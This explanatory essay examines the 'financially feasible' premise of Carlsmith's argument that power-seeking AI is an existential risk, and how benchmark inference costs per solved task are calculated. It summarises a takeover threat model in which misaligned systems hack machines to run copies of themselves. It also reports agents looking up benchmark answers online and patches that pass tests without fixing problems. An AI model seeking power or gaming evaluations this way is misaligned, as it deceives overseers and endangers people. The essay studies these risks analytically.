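# Inference cost per task and whether advanced planning AI is financially feasible

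## What does "possible and financially feasible" require?

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. One leading version of the argument starts from a claim about what people will be able to build, and that claim has a part about money. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gave six premises, all with a deadline of 2070:

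1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build AI systems of a certain powerful kind (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
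5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The percentages are Carlsmith's own rough degrees of belief. He conditions each probability after the first on the earlier premises being true, so he can multiply the six numbers to get about 5%. (In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the separate premises.) Because he multiplies the numbers, halving the 65% for premise 1 and leaving the others unchanged would also halve the 5%.

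In its short form, premise 1 is that by 2070 "it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems". APS is Carlsmith's abbreviation for systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, at a high level of performance, bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, as long as the whole more or less fully automates the tasks. (Its cost is then the cost of all the parts.)

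Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective it has.

Strategic awareness requires a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and use the answers in planning. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board.

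All three conditions concern what a system can do. Carlsmith gives no price, budget or comparison for deciding whether a system is financially feasible, either in these definitions or in the short passage where he defends the 65%. That number comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't set out, and he adds that going below something like 10% would seem to him "weirdly confident". He gives one probability for APS systems being both possible and financially feasible, so the other 35% includes futures in which nobody knows how to build one and futures in which people know how but can't afford to. He doesn't say how likely each is.

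Premise 1 is about *building* APS systems, so a laboratory that built one, ran it for an afternoon and switched it off would make the premise true. Premises 4 and 5 require much more, because the systems must be out in the world doing damage that adds up. Carlsmith uses "deployment" for the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence. He allows for "unintentional deployment", where a system breaks out of its training environment without anyone deciding to release it. Outside such cases, somebody has to keep paying to run the systems.

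### Building a model and running it

Training produces a model, and the developer pays for it once, before anyone uses the model. Inference is running the trained model, and it costs money on every use. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers usually charge for each input and output token. An agent that works on a research problem for a long time uses many tokens, and each token in an abandoned attempt costs as much as one in the final answer.

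The two costs behave differently as use grows. If training costs *T*, the model does *N* tasks over its lifetime, and inference costs *c* per task, then the average cost of a task is

*T*/*N* + *c*.

Suppose training costs $1 billion. That adds $1 million to the cost of each task if the model performs a thousand tasks, and $1,000 if it performs a million. With enough users, a provider can spread the training cost so widely that it adds almost nothing to the price of a single task, though a developer that replaces its models every few months has fewer tasks to spread each training cost over. The term *c* isn't divided among tasks, because every task needs its own tokens and its own share of the chips and electricity to produce them. Serving many users at once uses the hardware more efficiently, which lowers *c* somewhat, but not to anywhere near zero.

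A model that is very expensive to train can therefore be cheap to use if enough people use it. But if inference costs millions of dollars per task, each task will keep costing that much until the technology improves.

### Four readings of the clause

Suppose an APS system does what a capable researcher does in a year, and the inference for that work comes to $5 million. Is it financially feasible? That depends on which of four things the clause means:

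- (a) some government or company could pay for it;
- (b) it costs less than people doing the same work;
- (c) many copies of it could run;
- (d) somebody can afford to train it.

If the clause requires only a buyer, the system easily meets it. Plenty of companies and nearly every government could find $5 million for research they badly wanted. Power for a country or its allies, prestige, and getting there before a rival are all motives Carlsmith lists for deploying an APS system, and they have little to do with saving on wages. This reading is enough for the weakest version of premise 4, because that premise is about *some* deployed systems, and a single determined buyer can supply those.

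The same system fails if its cost is compared with that of human labour. If a researcher costs an employer $250,000 a year with overheads (a round figure for illustration), the machine costs twenty times as much. This reading of "financially feasible" matters most for premise 2, since an ordinary firm automates work to spend less on it or earn more from it. But an APS system by definition outperforms the best humans at something, and where no human could have done the work, there is no wage to compare with the system's cost. A customer might also pay more for speed, as when a pharmaceutical company pays $5 million to get a year's research within days. So a system can cost far more than the people it replaces and still find customers, though probably not many.

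Financial feasibility depends on how many copies need to run. At $5 million per researcher-year, a hundred copies working all year would cost $500 million, which a large company could pay. A hundred thousand would cost $500 billion, which only a very rich state or a group of the largest firms could consider spending, and a million would cost $5 trillion. This reading fits premise 5, where the power-seeking has to scale "in aggregate", and the trillion dollars of collective damage in premise 4. Carlsmith says a misaligned system seeking power could use extra computing resources to run many copies of itself, or to run faster, and might get those resources by buying, renting, manufacturing or hacking. Someone else pays for copies that run on hacked machines, so the supply of chips limits their number more than the price does.

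The example does not specify the cost of training, which is separate from the $5 million. Several companies could build the system if training cost $1 billion, but perhaps nobody would if it cost $5 trillion. "Build" most naturally refers to this cost, and every later premise depends on someone being able to pay it, since a system must be trained before it can be deployed. The cost of training also affects premise 4, because it partly determines how many actors can build APS systems. Carlsmith argues that the more such actors there are, the more likely it is that one will be careless. In a footnote, he connects training to premise 5 as well. If producing a system took enormous resources, the further training it needed to improve itself could take even more, which would slow its rise.

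These readings can't simply be ranked from weak to strong. A system that costs less than human workers will normally have a buyer, but there may not be enough chips to run it in large numbers. Large numbers don't imply low cost either, since a state could run ten thousand copies at a heavy loss for military reasons.

Read literally, premise 1 requires only that somebody can afford the training and somebody can pay for at least some use. Accepting it settles almost nothing about how the damage in premises 4 and 5 comes about. If the price stayed at $5 million, a defender of the argument would have to explain how a few hundred very expensive systems do a trillion dollars of harm and then disempower nearly everybody. Carlsmith's examples suggest some answers. A system skilled in science might design a novel virus, and a system in control of automated weapons might use them, and neither needs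 many copies. Still, these scenarios are narrower than one in which APS systems do much of the economy's work, and the argument is strongest when the systems are cheap enough to be used everywhere.

### The threshold in Carlsmith's footnotes

Carlsmith comes closest to naming a cost standard in his footnotes. For readers who want more precision than "advanced capability" offers, he favours a threshold at which unaided machines can do roughly any task "better and more cheaply than human workers". This extends the comparison with human labour to nearly the whole economy. But he doesn't think the threats he describes require this level of automation, so the footnote shouldn't be read as a definition of financial feasibility. An APS system needs to excel at *some* powerful tasks, and a machine that did only those, at a loss, could still be one.

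Carlsmith refers to a 2017 survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues for the wording of this threshold, and he also cites it as one of the few data points alongside his 65% estimate. The experts' median probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was worded. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith calls these views notably inconsistent and advises against giving the specific numbers much weight.

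Even so, the survey question includes a price condition, while his other data points, as he describes them, do not. One is a model by Ajeya Cotra, based on extrapolation from the human brain and from trends in machine learning, which gives more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. The others come from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast gave 54% to human-machine parity by 2040. So only some of his evidence requires machines to be cheap as well as capable, which is one more reason not to read a particular cost standard into his 65%.

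Later forecasts suggest how much the choice of threshold could matter. For *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, to review Carlsmith's argument. Their aggregate forecast in May 2023 gave premise 1 a probability of 80%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. The same project put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) by 2070 at only 40%. Carlsmith notes that the two numbers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he doubts that the difference in thresholds is big enough to explain so large a gap. He reports no separate forecast for cost, and we can't tell from the 80% whether the forecasters considered money.

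### Feasibility and incentives

Price affects incentives, since nobody has much reason to buy something that costs more than it brings in, but Carlsmith uses premise 2 to ask whether automation will take the form of APS systems. He assumes at the outset that there are strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general. But he thinks collections of specialised tools without strategic awareness might do the job instead, and this accounts for most of the 20% probability he gives to premise 2 being false.

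Cost also affects incentives, as Carlsmith uses the term. In his example, people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, so there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, if an APS system is the cheapest way to automate research, laboratories have an incentive to build one even though none of them wants strategic awareness in its research software.

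Feasibility depends on how the cost of the APS system compares with a budget or a wage, while incentives depend on how it compares with the cost of other machines that do the same work. If the APS system costs $5 million per researcher-year, it is cheaper than a set of specialised tools that costs $8 million and more expensive than a set that costs $1 million. The price of the tools doesn't change whether anybody can afford the APS system.

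This makes it easy to count a high price twice. Someone who reads the feasibility clause as "cheaper than people", and lowers the probability of premise 1 because the machines look expensive, shouldn't then lower premise 2 for the same reason, because Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 already assumes premise 1. But if premise 1 requires only that some buyer exists, the price has to be counted under premise 2 or under the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" in premise 3, or it will be left out entirely.

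Later restatements of the argument have made the clause less visible. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) keeps the words "possible and financially feasible" but labels the premise "Possibility", and the objections to it that he mentions are technological. They doubt that anyone will build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. His own criticism is of the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power on a catastrophic scale. He also makes the premises unconditional, so a high price counts against both Possibility and Incentives. Anyone who multiplied the two probabilities as if they were independent would count the price twice.

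*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces premise 1 with the claim that the relevant systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future", which doesn't mention financial feasibility. This condition is stricter in one respect, because developing a system means somebody has paid to train it, whereas a merely feasible system might never be built. But it leaves open how much the system costs to run.

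## How is the cost of a solved task worked out?

The $5 million researcher-year was an illustration. Most real figures for inference cost come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of judging success. An evaluator runs a model on the tasks, multiplies the tokens used by the provider's prices, and counts the tasks solved.

Not all tokens cost the same. Output tokens, which include the private reasoning that most current models write before they answer, usually cost several times as much as input tokens. Repeated input is cheaper, because the provider can store the work of processing a text in a "cache" and reuse it when the same text comes back. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used this sum to price tens of thousands of logged attempts by AI agents:

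token cost = new input × input price + input read from the cache × cache-reading price + input written to the cache × cache-writing price + output × output price.

Adding any money the agent spends on tools, such as paid searches or rented computers, gives the total cost per attempt, *c*.

Most of an agent's bill is for input. A language model has no memory between calls, so the harness (the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls) typically resends the whole record of the work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the model. The input comes to 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 2.55 million, and the output to 25,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a news article about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, gives that model's list price as $10 per million input tokens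 and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices the input costs $25.50 and the output $1.25. If the provider charges a tenth of the input price for repeated text, and nothing extra for storing it, the whole attempt costs about $4.70, and input is still most of it. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source software, and found that input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on each problem as a multi-turn chat about code used.

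### From attempts to solved tasks

The buyer pays for failed attempts too. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, so that a failure makes the next try neither more nor less likely to work. The buyer always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* is then back at the start. The average number of attempts *N* therefore satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. The expected cost per solved task is

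*c*/*p*.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure for language models in *Cost-of-Pass*. If a model can never solve the task, *p* is zero and the cost is infinite. They compare the result with the cost of hiring a qualified expert for the same problem and take the lower figure, which amounts to the "cheaper than people" reading of Carlsmith's feasibility clause.

If a model attempts 100 tasks at $2 each and solves 40, each solved task costs $200/40 = $5. On a benchmark, an automatic test identifies the correct answers at almost no cost, but in other settings a person may have to check them. If checking each answer costs $3, each attempt costs $5 in total, and the cost per solved task rises to $5/0.4 = $12.50. Checking accounts for $7.50 of that, which would remain even if tokens were free. Srinivasan and Menzies acknowledge that they leave out human review, tools and hosting,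 so their dollar figures are more comparable to the $5 than to the $12.50.

The count of solved tasks can also be wrong. Some software patches pass the benchmark's tests without properly fixing the problem. If a quarter of the 40 solutions were like that, the real cost would be $200/30, or about $6.67 per solved task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, also found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks.

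Even an honest count of solved tasks gives an imprecise success rate when the benchmark is small. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks. The best run cost $170.78, five times as much as another that cost $34.16. The cheaper run scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but with so few tasks they couldn't rule out that the two agents were equally good. An error in the success rate *p* causes an error in the cost per solved task, *c*/*p*, so small differences in that cost are often meaningless.

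### What a benchmark average hides

The formula *c*/*p* gives the expected cost of solving one task by retrying it, while a benchmark's total cost divided by its number of successes gives an average across many tasks, often tried once each. The two figures can therefore mean very different things even when they are equal, as in the example, where both are $5.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 tasks are easy, with a success rate of 75%, and 50 are hard, with a success rate of 5%. The model still solves 40 on average, and the benchmark still reports $5 per solved task. But an easy task costs $2/0.75 = $2.67 to solve and a hard one costs $2/0.05 = $40. Someone who needed all 100 solved would pay an average of about $21 each. The same 40% could also come from 40 tasks that the model always solves and 60 that it never does, in which case retrying would not solve the other 60.

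This example assumes that hard tasks cost no more per attempt than easier ones, which is optimistic. Across Srinivasan and Menzies's 34 runs, tasks that agents solved less than 30% of the time cost $4.38 per attempt, while tasks they solved 30% to 70% of the time cost $2.59. If the success rates were, say, 15% and 50%, each solved task would cost about $29 in the harder group and $5 in the easier one.

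Bai and colleagues found that the models they tested generally used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, probably because an agent cannot reliably recognise when to give up. GPT-5 used fewer than half a million extra tokens on the failed problems, while Kimi K2 used about two million.

It is also hard to predict which tasks will be expensive. Software developers' estimates of how long each problem would take a person only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent needed. About 7% of the problems estimated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30. Wording also affects cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026)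 reports that replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%.

The cost of expensive tasks matters more to Carlsmith's premise than the average cost. The research or hacking he has in mind is likely to resemble the harder half of a benchmark, particularly if success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### Prices, settings and waste

Evaluators nearly always calculate the cost of a task from list prices. The provider's own cost of serving a token, which includes chips, electricity and staff, may be lower than the list price, or higher if the provider sells at a loss to win customers. A company that runs its own model pays the serving cost, so the list price overstates its expenses if the margin is large. A subsidised price may not last. Outsiders seldom know the serving cost, which limits what they can infer from a published cost per task.

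OpenAI cut the list prices of o3, a reasoning model, by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Srinivasan and Menzies found 16 o3 runs on a public leaderboard that were still priced at the old rates, which made them look five times as expensive as they would at the new ones. Cheaper serving, a thinner margin or both could explain the cut, and we can't tell which from the prices alone.

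Price per token can also be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. According to TNW, GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis a task cost only 75% more. Astra must therefore have used roughly 30% fewer tokens per task, weighted by price.

Caching can cause accounting errors. In one case, Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated a published cost of $489.29 as $41.76, lower by a factor of 11.7, apparently because the log had counted cached tokens twice. Such errors are rare, though. Across 333 runs, the median published cost matched their calculation.

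Cost also depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Raising it usually produces more output tokens but doesn't always improve the answers. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, higher effort left accuracy the same or lowered it. Bai and colleagues similarly found that accuracy stopped rising once runs reached a middling cost, and that in the most expensive runs, models often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

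An evaluator may also deliberately spend more than a task needs. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with $2 spent on each, and 41 with $20 spent on each. An evaluator testing the model's limits has good reason to spend the $20, and will report about $49 per solved task. A buyer satisfied with 40 solutions could get them for $5 each, because the one extra solution adds $1,800 to the total. Reported spending is therefore often an upper limit on what a given score needs to cost. This matters when interpreting results like o3's on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, whose cost attracted nearly as much attention as the score.

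Accidental waste can raise the cost of a solved task. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solved 72.9% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle tried. OpenAI's service was unstable during the test, and the many failed calls and retries pushed up the cost. Dividing $38.99 by the success rate gives about $53 per puzzle solved, compared with the $17 per puzzle that Land lists for a panel of humans.

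### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The harness can change both the cost and the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of general intelligence. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by acting. In September 2026, the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long.

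ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score on the Standard harness as 62.7%, for $26,098, and the best on the Provider Adapter as 99.9%, for $18,817. Both runs used the "semi-private" games, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, numbers at 55. That makes about $475 per game on the Standard harness and $342 on the Provider Adapter. The same division gives these costs at every level of reasoning effort:

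| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| high | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| none | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

Less reasoning made the games more expensive, probably because a model that reasons less about each move makes more moves, and every extra move requires another call to the model. ARC Prize limits the cost of unsuccessful attempts by stopping a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the typical human.

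OpenAI had found something similar two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that make its models look good, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra also show a reduction in tokens. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter.

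The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it treats every model the same. The Provider Adapter figure is more useful for judging financial feasibility, because Carlsmith counts an assembly of parts as one system, and a buyer would choose the set of parts that does the job for less.

Astra's cost per solved game is at least $475, but the exact figure depends on how many games it finished, which can't be worked out from its score of 62.7%. The score for each level is based on the ratio of a typical human's number of actions to the model's, squared, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every game inefficiently or by finishing only some of them efficiently. Dividing $475 by 0.627 to get $757 per solved game would be correct only if the score were the share of games finished.

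Astra's average score of 99.9% almost certainly means it finished all 55 games. Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level earns nothing. The public games have between six and ten levels, and if the semi-private ones are similar, leaving even one game unfinished would have brought the average below 99.8%. The cost per solved game is therefore $342, the same as the cost per attempt.

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra cost 27 times as much, but that comparison doesn't account for people's failed attempts. The table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds up to 342 attempts at the public games and 145 completions, a success rate of 42%. The human cost per solved game is then $12.78/0.42 + $5, or about $35.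 Some testers received up to $140 a session, which would raise it to about $42. Astra therefore cost eight to ten times as much as a human per solved game.

The real gap is probably smaller, since the semi-private games are harder than the public ones and people would fail at them more often. Tester pay also excludes the costs of recruiting people and running a test centre. ARC Prize also makes a comparison with the electricity a human brain would use, which it puts at less than a tenth of a cent per game. That figure is interesting for the study of efficiency, but hiring a person costs more.

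### What evaluators publish

ARC Prize is unusual in publishing a dollar figure beside each score, but its figures have gaps. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a limit that all the Astra runs exceed. Some entries also use another model's prices. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* points out that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the 25 public games. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a few of the 55 semi-private games accounted for most of Astra's cost.

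The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues run, offers the most detail. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, plotted accuracy against cost, and released the logs, which Srinivasan and Menzies used to find the double-counted tokens. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. The team skipped one of the most expensive models on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Cost data is therefore scarcest for expensive systems, where it would be most useful for assessing the feasibility clause.

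METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, does not include cost in its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Two models with the same horizon could therefore differ greatly in cost. METR has separately published curves of performance against spending, for example with its results for GPT-5. These curves help with the problem of overspending because they show where more money stops buying better results. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder, a technology news site, describes as the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement.

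Other evaluations often omit cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued early for controlling for cost when comparing agents, but a year later Kapoor and colleagues found that evaluations still rarely reported it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, lacks the detail needed to track the cost of each run.

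System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, usually report test scores but not what the tests cost to run, and they can leave out details of the method too. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's card for Astra didn't give the number of test items in its internal benchmark for false statements. Without that number, nobody could calculate the cost per task, even if OpenAI published the total cost.

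## What happens after a high score comes at a prohibitive cost?

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI model, now known as o3-preview, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if every square is right. Earlier language models had done badly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, o3-preview scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another.

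For each puzzle, the model produced 6 samples (separate tries) in the first configuration and 1,024 in the second. Dividing the token counts by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the second run did much the same thing as the first, but many more times. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system settled on an answer. It estimates that the second run used about 172 times as much compute. Time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, presumably because many samples ran in parallel.

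ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. By its current figures, o3-preview cost about $27 per puzzle with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024. ARC Prize wrote that the system "wouldn't quite be economical yet", but it based that judgment on the $27 run. The more expensive run cost 912 times what ARC Prize had paid a person. Raising the score from 75.7% to 87.5% added about $453,000 to the total bill, or some $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize nevertheless told readers to plan for these abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

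### Three prices for the same run

Nobody could buy o3-preview, so it had no list price, and ARC Prize has used three different rates to estimate its price. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) recorded a cost of $6,677 for running the 400 public puzzles with 6 samples each, which gives the first rate of about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize gave no cost for the high-compute runs at that point.

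In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI reasoning model. As Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported, this raised the estimate for the 1,024-sample run from about $3,000 per puzzle to about $30,000. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought o1-pro the closer comparison because of the amount of compute that o3-preview used at test time. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. Multiplying each rate by the number of tokens gives these costs per private puzzle:

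| Rate in use from | Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The estimated cost of the same run changed by a factor of ten. At the March 2025 rate, even the 6-sample run would have cost $20,100, twice the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The true cost could also be lower than all three estimates. OpenAI eventually sold output tokens from the released o3 at $8 per million, and at that rate the 1,024-sample run would have cost $456 per puzzle. But the released o3 is a smaller model, so this estimate is probably too low.

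ARC Prize's current table uses the latest rate, $80 per million tokens, in three of its four rows. The fourth row, for the 400 public puzzles with 6 samples, lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens. That is about $600 per million, which looks like a rate left over from March 2025. At $80 per million, the total would be $8,880, or $22 per puzzle instead of the $167 in the table.

The high-compute public run also has an odd token count. It used 9.5 billion tokens, only 86 times as many as the 6-sample run, despite taking about 172 times as many samples. Either its samples were about half as long or the count is incomplete. Willison had no token count for that run, so he multiplied the 6-sample run's cost of $6,677 by 172 to get $1.15 million. At the same price per token, 9.5 billion tokens would cost about $570,000.

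### From $4,560 to 52 cents

Once a high score has been reached, the useful quantity to track is the fixed-capability price, the lowest price of a given level of performance at a given date. On ARC-AGI-1, there are two levels to track, o3-preview's scores of 75.7% and 87.5%.

Cheap models fell well short of both for the first half of 2025. Some of the largest savings came with the smallest gains. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents per puzzle, while o1-pro had needed roughly $11 for a comparable score. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5, released in August, scored 65.7% for $0.51, and xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% for about $1.

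*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025), a forum comment, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the lower mark in November, scoring 75% for $0.493 per task. That is less than a tenth of what people were paid. If the starting price was $27, the cost fell 54-fold in eleven months. The comment uses $200, the estimate at the time, which would make the fall about 400-fold. A purpose-built system by Eric Pang had already scored 77.1% for $3.97, so the price of this level of performance had fallen below $5 by November 2025 at the latest.

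The higher mark took a little longer to reach. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from a survey of work on the benchmark, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives the estimate for Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* covers Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Fall from $4,560 |
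|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | $44.26 (estimate) | 103-fold |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 392-fold |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 2,400-fold |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 8,800-fold |

Opus 4.6 appears to be the first model to match o3-preview's best score for less than $5 a puzzle, fourteen months after o3-preview's run. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 84.7% for 17 cents a puzzle, arguably did so earlier, since a gap of about three puzzles in a hundred could easily be luck. The date of the first match barely depends on how the $5 is interpreted. If ARC Prize paid people $5 for every attempt, and they succeeded 77% of the time, as one study of online workers found, each solved puzzle cost about $6.50.

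ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of verified scores from June to November 2026, shows that high scores became common. Ten entries scored 98.5%, and in August Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by current standards, scored exactly 87.5%. The table lists no costs and starts too late to confirm the rows for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The size of the fall is much less certain than the crossing date because it depends on a price that ARC Prize had to guess. Between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro, the cost fell 392-fold at ARC Prize's current rate, 294-fold at its first rate, and about 2,900-fold at its second. A claim that "costs fell 390 times in a year" could therefore be off by a factor of several.

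### Where the saving came from

GPT-5.2 Pro cost less per puzzle than o3-preview because it used far fewer tokens, even though each token cost more. OpenAI charges $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, more than twice the $80 that ARC Prize now assumes for o3-preview, so $11.64 buys at most 69,000 output tokens. By comparison, o3-preview used 57 million tokens per puzzle, across 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each. GPT-5.2 Pro did the work of those 1,024 samples with little more than one sample's worth of tokens.

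This supports Vahdati and colleagues, who attribute the fall mostly to reduced parallelism: the newer system makes far fewer tries at each puzzle. They treat this as a reason to discount the fall. For a buyer it makes no difference, since a solved puzzle costs $12 or so either way. It does matter for extrapolation, because a developer can go from 1,024 tries to about one only once. (The saving may also be less complete than it looks. GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost twelve times as much as those of GPT-5.2 Thinking, perhaps because the Pro version does parallel work that doesn't appear in the token count.)

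The price still fell another 22-fold between GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, within a few months. That part of the drop must have come from cheaper tokens, shorter reasoning, or a developer charging less for whatever GPT-5.2 Pro's high price covers.

A single o3-preview sample cost about $4.45 at the current rate, slightly less than a person would cost. The 87.5% score was expensive because the model was unreliable on the harder puzzles and had to be sampled many times, so a more reliable model could remove nearly all of the expense at once. Better reliability saves much less on tasks where even one successful attempt is long and expensive.

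### The second set of puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, keeps the same format, but its puzzles require more steps in sequence. The released version of o3 scored 2.9% on it, at $2.52 per puzzle. People who took the test solved 60% of the puzzles on average, and Land gives a cost of $17 per puzzle for a panel of humans.

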